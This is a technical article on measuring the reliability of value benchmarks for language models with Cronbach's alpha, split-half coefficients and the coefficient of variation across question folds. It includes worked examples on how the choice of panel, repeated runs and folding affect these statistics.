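# Internal consistency and split-half reliability in value evaluations of language models: Cronbach's alpha and the coefficient of variation across question folds

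## What a value evaluation scores and what reliability means

A value evaluation scores which values a language model's answers express or favour. Researchers use these tests to compare models, look for cultural slants, and see whether a model favours values its developers never intended. Unlike most language model benchmarks, a value evaluation usually has no answer key, because there is no established correct answer to questions such as whether tradition should matter more than pleasure. Readers therefore need some other reason to trust the few scores it gives each model.

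Two statistics sometimes fill that gap. Cronbach's alpha, which comes from psychological testing, is high when the parts of a test rank the models similarly. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, and it measures how much a score varies across subsets of questions, relative to its mean. In *AdAEM*, Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025) built a value benchmark of 12,310 questions and scored 16 models on it. They split the questions at random into five equal subsets, called folds, and reported an alpha of 0.8991 and a CV of 0.2845. Whether those figures are reassuring depends on what the scores are and which kind of reliability the reader cares about.

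### From an answer to a score

Many value evaluations, including AdAEM, use the ten values in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory: self-direction (independent thought and action), stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism (pleasure), achievement (success by society's standards), power (status and control), security (safety and order), conformity (restraint that keeps the peace), tradition (respect for custom), benevolence (care for people close by) and universalism (concern for everyone, and for nature). Schwartz arranges them in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as benevolence and universalism, tend to occur together in the same person, while opposite values, such as universalism and power, tend to conflict.

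To measure these values in people, psychologists describe a fictional person and ask respondents to rate, on a six-point scale, how similar that person is to them. Some researchers give models the same questionnaire. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* (2024) used a 57-item version that divides the ten values into 19 narrower ones. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) replaced the fictional person with an everyday exchange.

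In one question, Han and colleagues show a model a message from someone who feels lonely and asks what to do, and a reply that suggests getting back in touch with family, old friends or colleagues. The prompt asks how similar the reply is to the model's "own thoughts" and allows only six answers, from "not like me at all" (1) to "very much like me" (6). The researchers ask the question six times, using three wordings, each with the options in two orders. If a model answers "like me" (5) three times and "somewhat like me" (4) three times, its score for the question is 4.5.

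Han and colleagues determined beforehand which values the 4.5 counts towards, using ratings from human volunteers. About 46 volunteers rated each reply and also filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. People who liked this reply tended to score high on achievement (a correlation of 0.49) and power (0.37), so the model's 4.5 goes into its averages for both values. The last step subtracts the model's average over all questions from its average for each value. If its achievement questions average 3.6 and all questions average 3.9, its achievement score is −0.3. The subtraction adjusts for models that rate nearly everything high or low. It also makes every score relative, so −0.3 means that achievement ranks low compared with this model's other values. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.53 on benevolence, −0.24 on achievement and −0.53 on tradition.

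Other tests compute their scores differently. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) uses the probability the model assigns to each point on the scale, rather than a single chosen answer, and weights each question positively or negatively for the values it touches. In AdAEM, a model writes a free-text response to a contested question, such as whether limits on campaign finance would reduce the influence of private wealth on politics. Software extracts the reasons given in the response, and a classifier marks which of the ten values those reasons express, regardless of which side the model took. A rating system called TrueSkill then compares the models over all the questions, and the final score is a win rate against the other models. An AdAEM score therefore depends partly on the panel, the set of models tested together. Adding a strongly traditionalist model can lower the other models' win rates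 on tradition even though those models haven't changed.

### True score, error and the panel

All of these numbers have some luck in them. Had Han and colleagues collected a different set of exchanges, GPT-4o would hardly have landed on exactly 0.53 again. Classical test theory, the oldest formal treatment of the problem, writes each observed score as a sum:

X = T + E

Here T is the true score, meaning the average a respondent would get over a very large number of equivalent tests, and E is random error. (A respondent is whatever the test scores and compares, for now a model.) "True" is a technical word here. It refers to a long-run average on this kind of test, and a test of the wrong thing has true scores too. If the errors average zero and have no correlation with the true scores, the variances add up, and reliability is the share that comes from real differences:

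Var(X) = Var(T) + Var(E)

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody ever observes T, so coefficients such as alpha only estimate this ratio, from the pattern of scores across questions.

People who quote reliability figures often miss a consequence of this ratio. As an example, two panels of four models take the same test, which is scored from 0 to 100 and misses every model's true score by exactly five points, up or down.

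| | Wide panel | Narrow panel |
|---|---|---|
| True scores | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 47, 49, 51, 53 |
| Errors | +5, −5, −5, +5 | +5, −5, −5, +5 |
| Observed scores | 25, 35, 55, 85 | 52, 44, 46, 58 |
| Variance of true scores | 500 | 5 |
| Variance of errors | 25 | 25 |
| Variance of observed scores | 525 | 30 |
| Reliability | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The test is equally accurate in both panels. It ranks all four models correctly in the wide panel, but in the narrow panel it ranks the model with the lowest true score second from the top. The reliability of 0.95 therefore applies to the test as used on the wide panel, and someone choosing between two similar models can't rely on it.

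Scores can vary widely across a real panel of models. Among the 44 models that Han and colleagues tested, one version of Mistral Small scored −0.22 on benevolence and the reasoning version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.95. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* points out that a benchmark of ability can likewise have high reliability overall and still fail to separate the strongest models once every question is easy for them.

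AdAEM deliberately widens the spread between models by searching for questions on which their expressed values diverge. According to AdAEM, generic questions draw the same bland answers from every model, which means a tiny Var(T). Searching for divisive questions is a sensible way to build a test meant to tell models apart, but it means that a good reliability figure for AdAEM partly reflects the choice of questions that split models like the ones used in the search. Later models might not diverge on the same questions.

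### Four things "stable" can mean

A claim that a benchmark's scores are stable can have any of four meanings, and scores that are stable in one sense may not be stable in the others.

*Would other questions of the same kind rank the models alike?* Alpha addresses this question. Psychologists call the property internal consistency.

The CV across folds indicates whether one model's score would stay at the same level on other questions. This differs from whether the models' ranking would hold, because a fold full of awkward dilemmas might lower every model's score by ten points without changing their order. The ranking can also change when scores shift only slightly. In the narrow panel above, an error of five points was small relative to a score near 50, but it was enough to scramble the ranking.

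When alpha and the CV are calculated over question folds from a single pass, they don't show whether a repeat run would give the same answers. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can draw different answers. Han and colleagues set temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero. *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) instead measured the variation by giving models personality questionnaires 100 times and computing the CV of the scores on each trait. This CV has the same formula as AdAEM's but measures variation across repeat runs rather than question folds, so anyone reading a CV has to find out what varied.

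If every fold uses the same prompt and format, neither statistic shows whether another prompt or setting would give the same result. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research in *Large language model psychometrics* and found that models often reach alphas above 0.8 on multiple-choice personality tests but give inconsistent results across different versions of a test, because small changes to the prompt shift their answers. Changing the setting can also change the result. *ValueBench* (2024) gives an example in which a model's rating of a statement conflicts with the advice it gives a user who asks about the same matter.

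The remedy depends on which of the four is failing. Adding questions makes a ranking more stable if it varies with which questions were sampled, but it doesn't make a score less sensitive to the wording of the prompt.

### Reliability and validity

A value evaluation that passed on all four counts could still measure something other than the intended values. A score is valid if it measures what its authors say it measures, and a test can be highly reliable without being valid. The University of Virginia Library's *Using and Interpreting Cronbach's Alpha* gives the example of someone who measures belief in equality by recording people's height. The readings would be very consistent but useless as a measure of that belief. Validity does require reliability, however, because scores that are mostly noise cannot be valid measures of anything.

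In one *Value Portrait* item, a lonely letter-writer is advised to ring family and old friends, and agreement with that advice counts towards achievement and power. Most readers would have guessed benevolence, but among the volunteers benevolence correlated negatively with liking the reply (−0.34). Han and colleagues have a serious argument for trusting the volunteers over the guess. They took 20 items from each of two earlier datasets, ValueNet and FULCRA, whose value labels came from annotators or software, and checked the labels against responses from people who had filled in Schwartz's questionnaire. The check supported only one ValueNet label and two FULCRA labels.

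Their own method is vulnerable to chance results, though. With 520 replies and ten values, they tested 5,200 correlations at the 5% significance level, and 549 passed. If no reply were really connected to any value, about 260 would have passed by chance. About twice as many did, so some of the links must be real, but a fair number of the labels may only reflect which 46 people happened to answer.

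Alpha cannot detect any of this. In *Value Portrait*, alphas across the models range from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power, so the models that endorse one power item tend to endorse the others. That is evidence that the power items have something in common, but showing that it is a taste for power requires evidence other than alpha. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the extreme example of a test made of copies of one item, which would have perfect consistency.

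### Where the coefficients come from

A tester can estimate a test's reliability by splitting it into two halves and correlating the scores. Each half is shorter than the full test and so noisier, which makes the correlation underestimate the full test's reliability. In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown each published a formula that corrects for this, and the corrected figure is called split-half reliability. This figure still depends on how the test is split. Lee Cronbach's 1951 paper addressed that problem with coefficient alpha, which is roughly the average over every possible way of halving the test. Alpha also extended an existing formula for yes-or-no items to items with graded answers.

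Split-half reliability and Cronbach's alpha appealed to psychologists largely because they need only one test session, so researchers don't have to retest the same people later. They are convenient for value benchmarks too, since a single pass through the questions supplies all the data. Ye and colleagues describe conventional AI benchmarking as collecting many questions and averaging the results, with little attention to whether the questions measure one well-defined thing. That is tolerable when each question has a right answer, but values can't be observed directly. Psychology offered decades of practice at measuring such things, along with the conventional alpha threshold of 0.70 that Han and colleagues use.

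Psychologists can easily test hundreds of people, as van der Wal and colleagues note, but hundreds of language models are much harder to find; AdAEM has 16. Van der Wal and colleagues also point out that anyone who applies psychometric methods to models must first decide what corresponds to the human test-taker, and that there is more than one candidate.

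## Choosing what counts as a respondent and what counts as an item

Alpha and split-half reliability are both computed from a table of scores. Each row is a respondent, each column is an item, and each cell is that respondent's score on that item. Psychologists seldom have to think about the layout, because the people who took the test go in the rows and the questions go in the columns. With language models, several things could serve as respondents or as items, and the choice can move alpha from near zero to near one.

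Alpha is high when respondents' totals vary much more than they would if the columns were unrelated. This happens when respondents who score high in one column also score high in the others, which spreads the totals apart. If respondents rank differently from column to column, their high and low scores cancel out and the totals bunch together.

A single model that answers each question once therefore has no alpha. Suppose a tester gives one model 1,000 questions about tradition and records 1,000 scores. The table has one row and therefore one total, so the tester can't calculate the variance between totals. Adding questions makes the row longer but doesn't add another total. The tester can still measure how much the scores vary along the row, which is roughly what the CV across folds does, but alpha depends on differences between rows, so the tester needs more than one.

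### Four layouts

| Rows | Columns | What a high alpha would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Questions or folds | The questions rank these models alike |
| One model under many personas or prompts | Questions | A prompt that shifts one answer shifts the others the same way |
| Answers that a judge has marked | Repeated runs of the judge | The judge ranks the answers alike each time |
| The values themselves | Folds | One model's values come in much the same order in every fold |

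**Using models as rows** is the natural layout for a benchmark that compares models, and *Value Portrait* uses it. Its weakness is that it usually yields few rows. AdAEM has thousands of questions, but its panel of models is too small to show how alpha would look on other models. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, collected 102 models for a set of mathematics questions by using only open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and they warn that their results may not carry over to larger ones. A test designed for people may also fail to capture differences between models at all, a possibility that Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise about personality questionnaires in *Personality Without Persons?*.

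**One model as a population.** Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, got round the shortage of respondents by creating many from one model. Each prompt told the model to answer in keeping with one of 50 short self-descriptions from an existing dialogue dataset, with details such as a favourite holiday or a peanut allergy. Combining these with five ways of introducing the question and five versions of the answer scale gave 50 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 prompts, each treated as a respondent. The model answers every question under every prompt, so alpha can be calculated for that model on each personality trait. Ye and colleagues call this the "LLM as a population" perspective, and they cite work that used similar prompts to create hundreds of simulated participants for measuring values.

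Reliability differed widely between models. PaLM 62B, which was trained only to predict text, had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67. (Alpha turns negative when items tend to move against each other.) Flan-PaLM 62B, which is the same size but was also trained to follow instructions, had reliability figures that averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. When a prompt made Flan-PaLM's answer to one extraversion item more extraverted, its answers to the other extraversion items tended to move with it, while PaLM's answers did not consistently move together.

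A high alpha in this layout doesn't prove that the model has a stable personality, because alpha depends on the model's answers varying across prompts. A model that gave identical answers under all 1,250 prompts would be perfectly stable, but its alpha would be undefined because its rows would all be the same. Serapio-García and colleagues had this problem on a smaller scale with another version of Flan-PaLM, where they had to remove two items that had no variance before they could compute reliability. Alpha also can't separate the sources of the variation, since the rows differ in answer format as well as in self-description.

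The choice of personas matters as much as the choice of models does in an ordinary panel. In *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models to Simulate Personality* (2025), the prompt describes the personality the model should express, and the alphas for five traits range from 0.87 to 0.94. If some prompts ask for an anxious character and others for a calm one, the personas' neuroticism scores will differ widely as long as the model complies, so alphas like these mostly reflect how well it follows instructions.

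*The Personality Trap* (2026) shows this more clearly, because it reports alphas for the same models on the same questionnaire with different mixes of personas. GPT-4's alpha for neuroticism was 0.94 with the baseline mix and 0.71 with a highly neurotic one. On psychoticism, a scale for tough-mindedness and hostility, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's alpha fell from 0.59 to 0.23 when the personas were high on that trait. The alphas probably fell because personas that all score near one end of a scale don't differ much on it, and the narrow panel of models had the same problem. The effect isn't universal, since Llama 3.2 3B's alpha for neuroticism barely changed (0.87 to 0.86).

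GPT-4's alpha for extraversion was 1.00 in every mix, while human answers are rarely that consistent. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, treats very high consistency as a warning sign, because the model may be playing a coherent character instead of responding to each item separately.

*Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that characters simulated on one model are not independent of each other, so findings apply only to that model, with the same settings and with prompts chosen in a similar way. Simulating more personas on that model can't support a claim about language models in general.

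Many evaluations use a second language model to mark free-text answers, and a tester may want to know whether that judge is consistent. *Integrated Framework for LLM Evaluation with Answer Generation* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had a judge model assess the same dataset in five independent runs. With the judged answers as rows and the runs as columns, alpha was 0.98, and every pair of runs correlated above 0.80.

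That is good evidence that the judge scores consistently across runs. Lee and colleagues also take it as a sign of "strong alignment with predefined criteria", but consistency doesn't establish that. A judge that always overrates long answers will do so in all five runs, and this bias won't reduce the agreement between them. The 0.98 is the reliability of the five-run average. If all the runs correlate about equally, a single run has a reliability of roughly 0.91, which is the relevant figure for anyone who plans to mark each answer once.

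In a value evaluation, this layout is useful for checking the scoring software, such as AdAEM's classifier. It can't test whether different questions rank the models alike, because the questions aren't in the columns.

**Values as rows.** A tester with only one model and one pass through the questions can still fill a table by putting the ten Schwartz values in the rows and the folds in the columns. Each cell is then the model's score for one value in one fold. If benevolence comes out on top and tradition at the bottom in every fold, alpha will be high. (Single questions won't do as columns here, since most of them bear on only one or two values.)

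This alpha does not show whether the test can tell models apart. If every model put benevolence first and tradition last, each could get an alpha of 0.95 and the test might still be useless for comparing them. The ten values used as rows are also a fixed list, not a sample from a larger pool, so it is unclear what population the alpha would generalise to. The alpha can support the claim that a model's profile is consistent across questions, and a paper that uses it should state that claim explicitly.

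### Why repeated runs are not respondents

The easiest way to add a row to the table is to run the same model again, and 100 runs give a tester as many rows as a decent psychology study. Counting those runs as separate respondents is what Lin calls pseudoreplication, the mistake of treating repeated observations of one thing as observations of many. Runs of one model version share the same parameters and training. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) acknowledges that separate runs may be independent draws from that model's distribution of answers, but they are not independent in the way that answers from different people are. A hundred runs can give a very precise estimate of one model's average, but they contain no information about any other model.

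In classical test theory, all 100 rows have the same true score because they come from the same model under the same conditions, so Var(T) is zero and every difference between rows is error. If the model answers each question in a fresh conversation, a chance traditionalist answer to one question doesn't make a traditionalist answer to the next any more likely, so alpha comes out near zero. The tester might conclude that the questions have nothing in common, even though the same questions could rank different models very consistently.

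Alpha can also be too high. If the model answers all the questions in one conversation, its earlier answers stay in its context, and a run that happens to start by defending tradition may keep defending it. The runs then differ from each other consistently, which raises alpha, but the increase reflects carry-over within each conversation. Serapio-García and colleagues avoided this by presenting every item separately.

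Repeated runs don't work as respondents at temperature 0, because the model picks its most probable next word each time and 100 runs give 100 rows that are identical or nearly so. If the rows are identical, the formula for alpha divides zero by zero. If they differ in a few places, alpha depends entirely on those few answers and could take almost any value.

Repeating the test at temperature 0 is still a worthwhile check on repeatability. Lin points out that answers can change even then because of rounding in the computation, changes to the provider's infrastructure, or unannounced model updates. He suggests 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95% confidence interval for the mean score is narrow enough, for instance ±0.2 on a five-point scale. He also warns about software that stores replies and reuses them when the same question comes in. Unless the tester switches this off, the answers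 will look perfectly consistent because the model was asked only once.

A subtler version of the mistake mixes models and runs. Sixteen models with 100 runs each make 1,600 rows, but a standard confidence interval for alpha will be far too narrow if each row is counted as a separate respondent, because there are only 16 models. The simplest fix is to average each model's runs so that each model has one row. Averaging also removes some of the run-to-run noise from the scores, so the resulting alpha applies to averages over 100 runs. Lin recommends averaging when the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the model-level score, and otherwise using a statistical method that accounts for the grouping of runs by model.

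### Splitting the runs or the panel

In a reliability check, repeated runs belong in the columns. Split-half reliability usually means splitting the questions, but a tester can instead split the runs or the panel, and each split tests something different.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, split the runs. They asked each ordinary benchmark question 20 times on its own and 20 times with about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of it, at temperature 1, and recorded the change in accuracy for each question. Overall accuracy usually changed very little because the gains and losses on individual questions, which were sometimes large, cancelled out.

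With so few trials, some of those changes could be luck. To check, Zhang and colleagues randomly split each question's trials into two halves, calculated the change in each half, and correlated the two sets of changes across questions. They did this for one model at a time and averaged over 200 random splits. The questions are the rows and the two halves are the columns. On MMLU-Pro, a mixed set of academic questions, the mean correlation over eight models was 0.73. After the correction to full length, every model reached at least 0.75, so the changes on that benchmark are mostly repeatable for a given model and question.

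They needed that figure to interpret another result. The changes had almost no correlation between different models, with an average of 0.00 on MMLU-Pro. Noise drags correlations towards zero, so a reader could suspect that the models really do stumble on the same questions and that noise hides it. Classical test theory gives the size of the drag:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first score × reliability of second score)

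If both reliabilities are 0.75, a true correlation of 0.30 would still appear as about 0.22, so noise alone can't explain an observed average of zero. The argument is weaker for some of the other benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues describe the corrected values there as comparable, but one model, gpt-oss-120b, had a split-half correlation of only 0.22 (0.36 after correction) on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

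The same design would suit a value evaluation. A tester could ask every question 20 times, split the trials, and check whether a model's unusual answers to particular questions recur. If they did, the answers would be repeatable, but only a split of the questions can test whether new questions would give the model the same score.

Dhar and colleagues used item response theory, a family of statistical models that describes each question by a few parameters. These include its difficulty, its discrimination (how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones) and its guessing parameter (the chance that even a very weak model gets it right). The parameters are estimated from the answers of one panel of models, so another panel might give different ones. For each of 11 languages, they made three random splits of their 102 models into two groups of 51. For each split, they estimated the parameters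 separately in each group and correlated the results across questions. The mean correlation was 0.61 to 0.62 for discrimination, depending on the version of the statistical model, and 0.71 for guessing.

Dhar and colleagues also report that each half correlates at about 0.87 with the full panel, but some of that agreement is automatic because the full panel includes that half. The correlation between the two separate halves is a fairer measure. Even that may be too high if the pool contains several fine-tuned versions of the same base model, since a random split will often put some of them in each half.

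Splitting the panel of models in half tests whether findings about the questions would hold for other models. This matters for any test whose questions were selected or weighted based on a panel's answers, as in AdAEM's search for divisive questions. If the questions that divide one half of the models don't divide the other half, there is little reason to expect them to divide next year's models.

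### How the choice of panel moves alpha

When models are the rows and folds are the columns, the tester still has to decide which models to include. This choice can affect alpha more than the questions do. For example, five fairly similar models might have the following scores on three folds.

| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 54 | 51 | 52 |
| B | 49 | 53 | 51 |
| C | 51 | 50 | 46 |
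| D | 48 | 47 | 52 |
| E | 48 | 49 | 49 |

The folds rank the models quite differently. Model D comes last on fold 2 and ties for first on fold 3. Alpha for this panel is 0.33, which is poor.

Now the tester adds a sixth model, an old and weak one that answers each question in a line or two. The scoring software finds few reasons of any kind in these answers, so the model scores 20 on every fold. Alpha jumps to 0.99, even though the other five models' scores haven't changed. The new model scores far below the rest on all three folds, and this gap is large enough to outweigh the inconsistencies across folds in the other five models' scores.

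Near-copies have a smaller effect. If the tester leaves out the weak model and adds two more versions of model A with identical scores, alpha rises from 0.33 to 0.56. Model A is above average on every fold, so each copy adds another row on which the folds agree. Adding two copies of model C instead, which is above average on fold 1 and last on fold 3, lowers alpha to 0.12. In both cases the tester learns nothing new about the questions, because the extra rows repeat answers already in the table.

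Panels often include several models from one developer, and these may share training data or a base model. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework* argues that even separate language models are not independent of one another. A panel of 16 models may therefore provide much less information than 16 unrelated respondents.

The remedy is to recompute alpha without the suspect models. Dhar and colleagues ran an equivalent check on languages. They had found that questions kept roughly the same order of difficulty across 11 languages, but they worried that related European languages were inflating the agreement, so they recalculated it without any Indo-European languages. On the mathematics questions, agreement rose slightly, from 0.544 to 0.560 on a scale from 0 to 1, so those languages had not inflated it. A tester of values can keep one model per family, then drop the most extreme model, and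 publish all the resulting alphas. In the example above, dropping the weak model takes alpha from 0.99 back to 0.33, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing among the other five.

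## Computing split-half reliability and Cronbach's alpha from question folds

With the panel settled and one row per model, a tester can compute either coefficient in a few lines of code. The steps run in this order:

1. Make one table of scores, with models in the rows and questions in the columns. Average any repeated runs, and flip reverse-keyed questions (those on which agreement counts against the value) so that a higher number always means more of the value. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, prepared scores this way for 25 models that had each answered every question 30 times.
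2. Shuffle the question numbers at random, and record the seed so that other people can reproduce the split.
3. Cut the shuffled list into k equal folds: two for split-half reliability, usually five or ten for alpha. Every model gets the same split. If fold 1 held different questions for different models, a difference between questions would look like a difference between models.
4. Score each model on each fold exactly as on the whole test.
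5. With two halves, correlate the models' scores on one half with their scores on the other. With more folds, compare the variances of the fold scores with the variance of the totals.
6. Correct the half-test correlation for length. Alpha needs no correction, because it already refers to the full test.
7. Go back to step 2, repeat many times and average.

### From half a test to a whole one

The correction for length follows from the way scores add up. Suppose the two halves correlate at r across the models, and each half's scores have a variance of 1. A share r of that variance is true differences between models, and 1 − r is error. When the tester adds the halves together, each model's true part doubles, which multiplies its variance by four. The two errors partly cancel, so their variance only doubles. The true share of the total is 4r / (4r + 2(1 − r)), which simplifies to the Spearman-Brown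 formula:

reliability of the full test = 2r / (1 + r)

Zhang and colleagues split repeated trials instead of questions and got an average correlation of 0.50 between halves on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Applying the formula gives a reliability of 0.67.

A more general version predicts the reliability of a test K times as long as one whose reliability is ρ:

new reliability = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

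Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a 50-question benchmark with a reliability of 0.80, which would reach 0.89 with 100 questions and 0.94 with 200. K can also be less than 1, to estimate how much reliability a shorter test would lose.

The derivation of the Spearman-Brown formula above assumed that both halves have the same variance, but real halves rarely match exactly. Cronbach (1951), in *Coefficient Alpha and the Internal Structure of Tests*, calculated how much unequal variances affect the estimate. If the halves correlate at 0.60 and one has a standard deviation 1.1 times the other's, the Spearman-Brown estimate is only 0.3% above the more exact figure. If the ratio is 1.5, it is about 5% above. Cronbach preferred a formula that doesn't assume equal variances, which divides four times the covariance of the halves by the variance of the total score. This equals alpha with two folds.

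The correction is also only approximate for rank correlations, as *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) notes, and it can produce impossible values when the correlation is negative. For example, a correlation of −0.5 between halves becomes −2. Kahveci, Bathke and Blechert (2024), in *Reaction-time task reliability is more accurately computed with permutation-based split-half correlations*, avoid this by using the absolute value of r in the denominator, which gives −0.67. For a value benchmark, a clearly negative average over many splits is a reason to look for a scoring mistake, such as a reverse-keyed question that was not reverse-scored.

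### Alpha from fold variances

The formula for alpha uses variances instead of a correlation, so it can take any number of folds:

alpha = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of fold variances / variance of totals)

Here k is the number of folds. A fold's variance is the variance of the models' scores on that fold, and a model's total is the sum of its scores over all k folds. Every variance in the formula runs down a column, across models, and never along a row. Dividing by the number of models or by one less makes no difference to alpha, provided the tester does the same throughout. (Two popular Python libraries, NumPy and pandas, have different defaults, so mixing them produces a wrong alpha without any error message.)

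Four models, scored on five folds, show the calculation in full.

| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 72 | 68 | 71 | 69 | 350 |
| B | 60 | 63 | 58 | 59 | 60 | 300 |
| C | 50 | 48 | 52 | 49 | 51 | 250 |
| D | 40 | 41 | 39 | 42 | 38 | 200 |
| Variance | 166.7 | 198.0 | 146.9 | 158.9 | 175.0 | 4,166.7 |

The first fold's scores average 55, so the models' scores differ from the average by 15, 5, −5 and −15 points. The squares of these differences add up to 500, and dividing by 3 gives a variance of 166.7. The variances of the five folds add up to 845.5.

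alpha = 5/4 × (1 − 845.5 / 4,166.7) = 1.25 × 0.797 = 0.996

If scores on the folds were unrelated, the variance of the totals would on average equal the sum of the fold variances, and the bracketed term would be zero. If all five folds gave identical scores, the variance of the totals would be 25 times that of one fold and the sum of the fold variances would be 5 times, so the bracketed term would be 1 − 5/25, or 0.8. The factor of 5/4 raises that maximum to 1.

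Now suppose the models' averages change from 70, 60, 50 and 40 to 56, 55, 54 and 53, while each model's deviations from its own average stay the same.

| Model | Fold 1 | Fold 2 | Fold 3 | Fold 4 | Fold 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 56 | 58 | 54 | 57 | 55 | 280 |
| B | 55 | 58 | 53 | 54 | 55 | 275 |
| C | 54 | 52 | 56 | 53 | 55 | 270 |
| D | 53 | 54 | 52 | 55 | 51 | 265 |
| Variance | 1.7 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 41.7 |

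The fold variances add up to 20.5, so alpha is 1.25 × (1 − 20.5/41.7), or 0.635. No model's scores vary more across folds than before. Model A's scores are still within two points of its average, and every model's CV is below 4% in both panels. But the gaps between neighbouring models have shrunk from ten points to one, so small variations between folds now change the models' ranking.

The standard error of measurement shows that the precision hasn't changed. It is the typical size of the error in one model's score, in the score's own units, and Stanford AIMS Lab gives the formula:

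standard error = standard deviation of the models' scores × √(1 − reliability)

The models' five-fold averages have a standard deviation of 12.9 in the wide panel and 1.29 in the narrow one. With alphas of 0.996 and 0.635, both panels have a standard error of 0.78 points. Papers that report alpha should also report the standard error, because readers can use it to judge which gaps between models are too small to trust.

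The same thing happens with real data. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) describes each judge model by an angle and compares the angles from random halves of the graded items, over 200 draws. For three grading rubrics, a judge's two angles differed by 2.3 to 2.5 degrees on average, and the judges' rankings in the two halves correlated at 0.96, 0.97 and 0.74. On another dataset, individual judges were slightly steadier, with an average difference of 2.2 degrees, but all 40 judges had angles between 85 and 90 degrees, and the correlation between halves was about zero.

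### Why the number of folds makes no difference

Splitting the questions into ten folds instead of five does not change alpha on average. In both cases, the average equals the alpha computed with each question as its own item.

Take n questions, and call the variance of the models' totals V. V is the sum of every question's variance plus twice the covariance of every pair of questions. (Two questions have a positive covariance when models that score high on one tend to score high on the other.) A fold's variance contains the variances of its own questions and twice the covariances of the pairs inside it. Subtracting all the fold variances from V therefore leaves only the pairs that the split has separated:

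fold alpha = k/(k − 1) × 2 × (sum of covariances of separated pairs) / V

The next step is to find how often a random split separates a given pair. Put one of the two questions in any fold. The other can land in any of the n − 1 remaining places, and n − n/k of those are in other folds. The probability that they end up apart is

(n − n/k) / (n − 1) = n(k − 1) / (k(n − 1))

Averaged over all equal-sized splits, then, each pair's covariance counts with that weight. Multiplying the weight by k/(k − 1) cancels every k:

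average fold alpha = n/(n − 1) × 2 × (sum of covariances of all pairs) / V

This exactly equals alpha computed with single questions as the items. With 100 questions, a given pair lands in different folds 80.8% of the time with five folds and 90.9% of the time with ten. The leading factors in the alpha formula, 5/4 and 10/9, exactly offset this difference.

Cronbach proved this for two halves. *Some Relationships Between Cronbach's Alpha and the Spearman-Brown Formula* (Warrens, 2015) credits a 1977 paper by Raju with extending it to any number of equal parts. Both results are algebraic, so they hold even when the questions break the assumptions of classical test theory. Alpha's link to reliability does depend on those assumptions. Alpha estimates reliability properly only if every question reflects the true differences between models equally strongly, and Warrens points out that real items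 usually don't. When the questions don't divide evenly into folds, a small discrepancy appears, but *On Cronbach's Alpha as the Mean of All Possible k-Split Alphas* (Warrens, 2014) shows that it becomes negligible as the number of questions grows. AdAEM's 12,310 questions divide exactly into five folds of 2,462.

Suppose there are four questions, two about religion and two about family life. Each has a variance of 1, questions on the same topic have a covariance of 0.5, and questions on different topics have a covariance of 0.1. Then V is 4 + 2 × (0.5 + 0.5 + 4 × 0.1), or 6.8, and alpha is 4/3 × 2.8/6.8, or 0.55. The four questions can be split in half in three ways.

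| Halves | Covariance between the halves | Alpha from the two halves |
|---|---|---|
| Both religion questions against both family questions | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| First religion and first family against the other two | 1.2 | 0.71 |
| First religion and second family against the other two | 1.2 | 0.71 |

The average of 0.24, 0.71 and 0.71 is 0.55, as it should be.

Folding adds no evidence. Alpha computed over five random folds of 10,000 questions is the alpha of the 10,000 questions, apart from random variation in how they were shuffled, so the five folds aren't five independent confirmations. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using the questions themselves as items. Folding can still be useful when some scores exist only for groups of questions, when a model has failed to answer a few questions, or when the tester wants to see how much a score varies across folds.

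### How far one shuffle can mislead

Alpha equals the average split-half coefficient over all possible splits, so a single random split can give a value above or below alpha. Cronbach measured this variation on two tests for people. For a ten-item morale scale, he computed the coefficients for all 126 ways of halving the test. They ranged from 0.609 to 0.797 and averaged 0.715, which was also alpha. For a 60-item mechanical reasoning test with an alpha of 0.811, fifteen random splits gave coefficients from 0.779 to 0.860.

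He concluded that the choice of split seldom matters in practice, since it moved the coefficients less than the choice of people did. With 200 people, that was reasonable. A panel of models is much smaller, and the scatter from shuffling grows as the panel shrinks. Its standard deviation is roughly

(1 − alpha) × √(2 / ((k − 1)(N − 1)))

where N is the number of models. This assumes that the models' deviations from question to question are similar in size and unrelated to each other, and the scatter is wider if they aren't. For 16 models and an alpha of 0.90, one random five-fold split has a standard deviation of about 0.02, and one split into halves about 0.04. For four models and an alpha of 0.635, as in the narrow panel, five folds give about 0.15, so a second shuffle might easily have produced 0.5 or 0.75. More folds mean less scatter. With every question in a fold of its own, there is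 only one way to split and no scatter at all.

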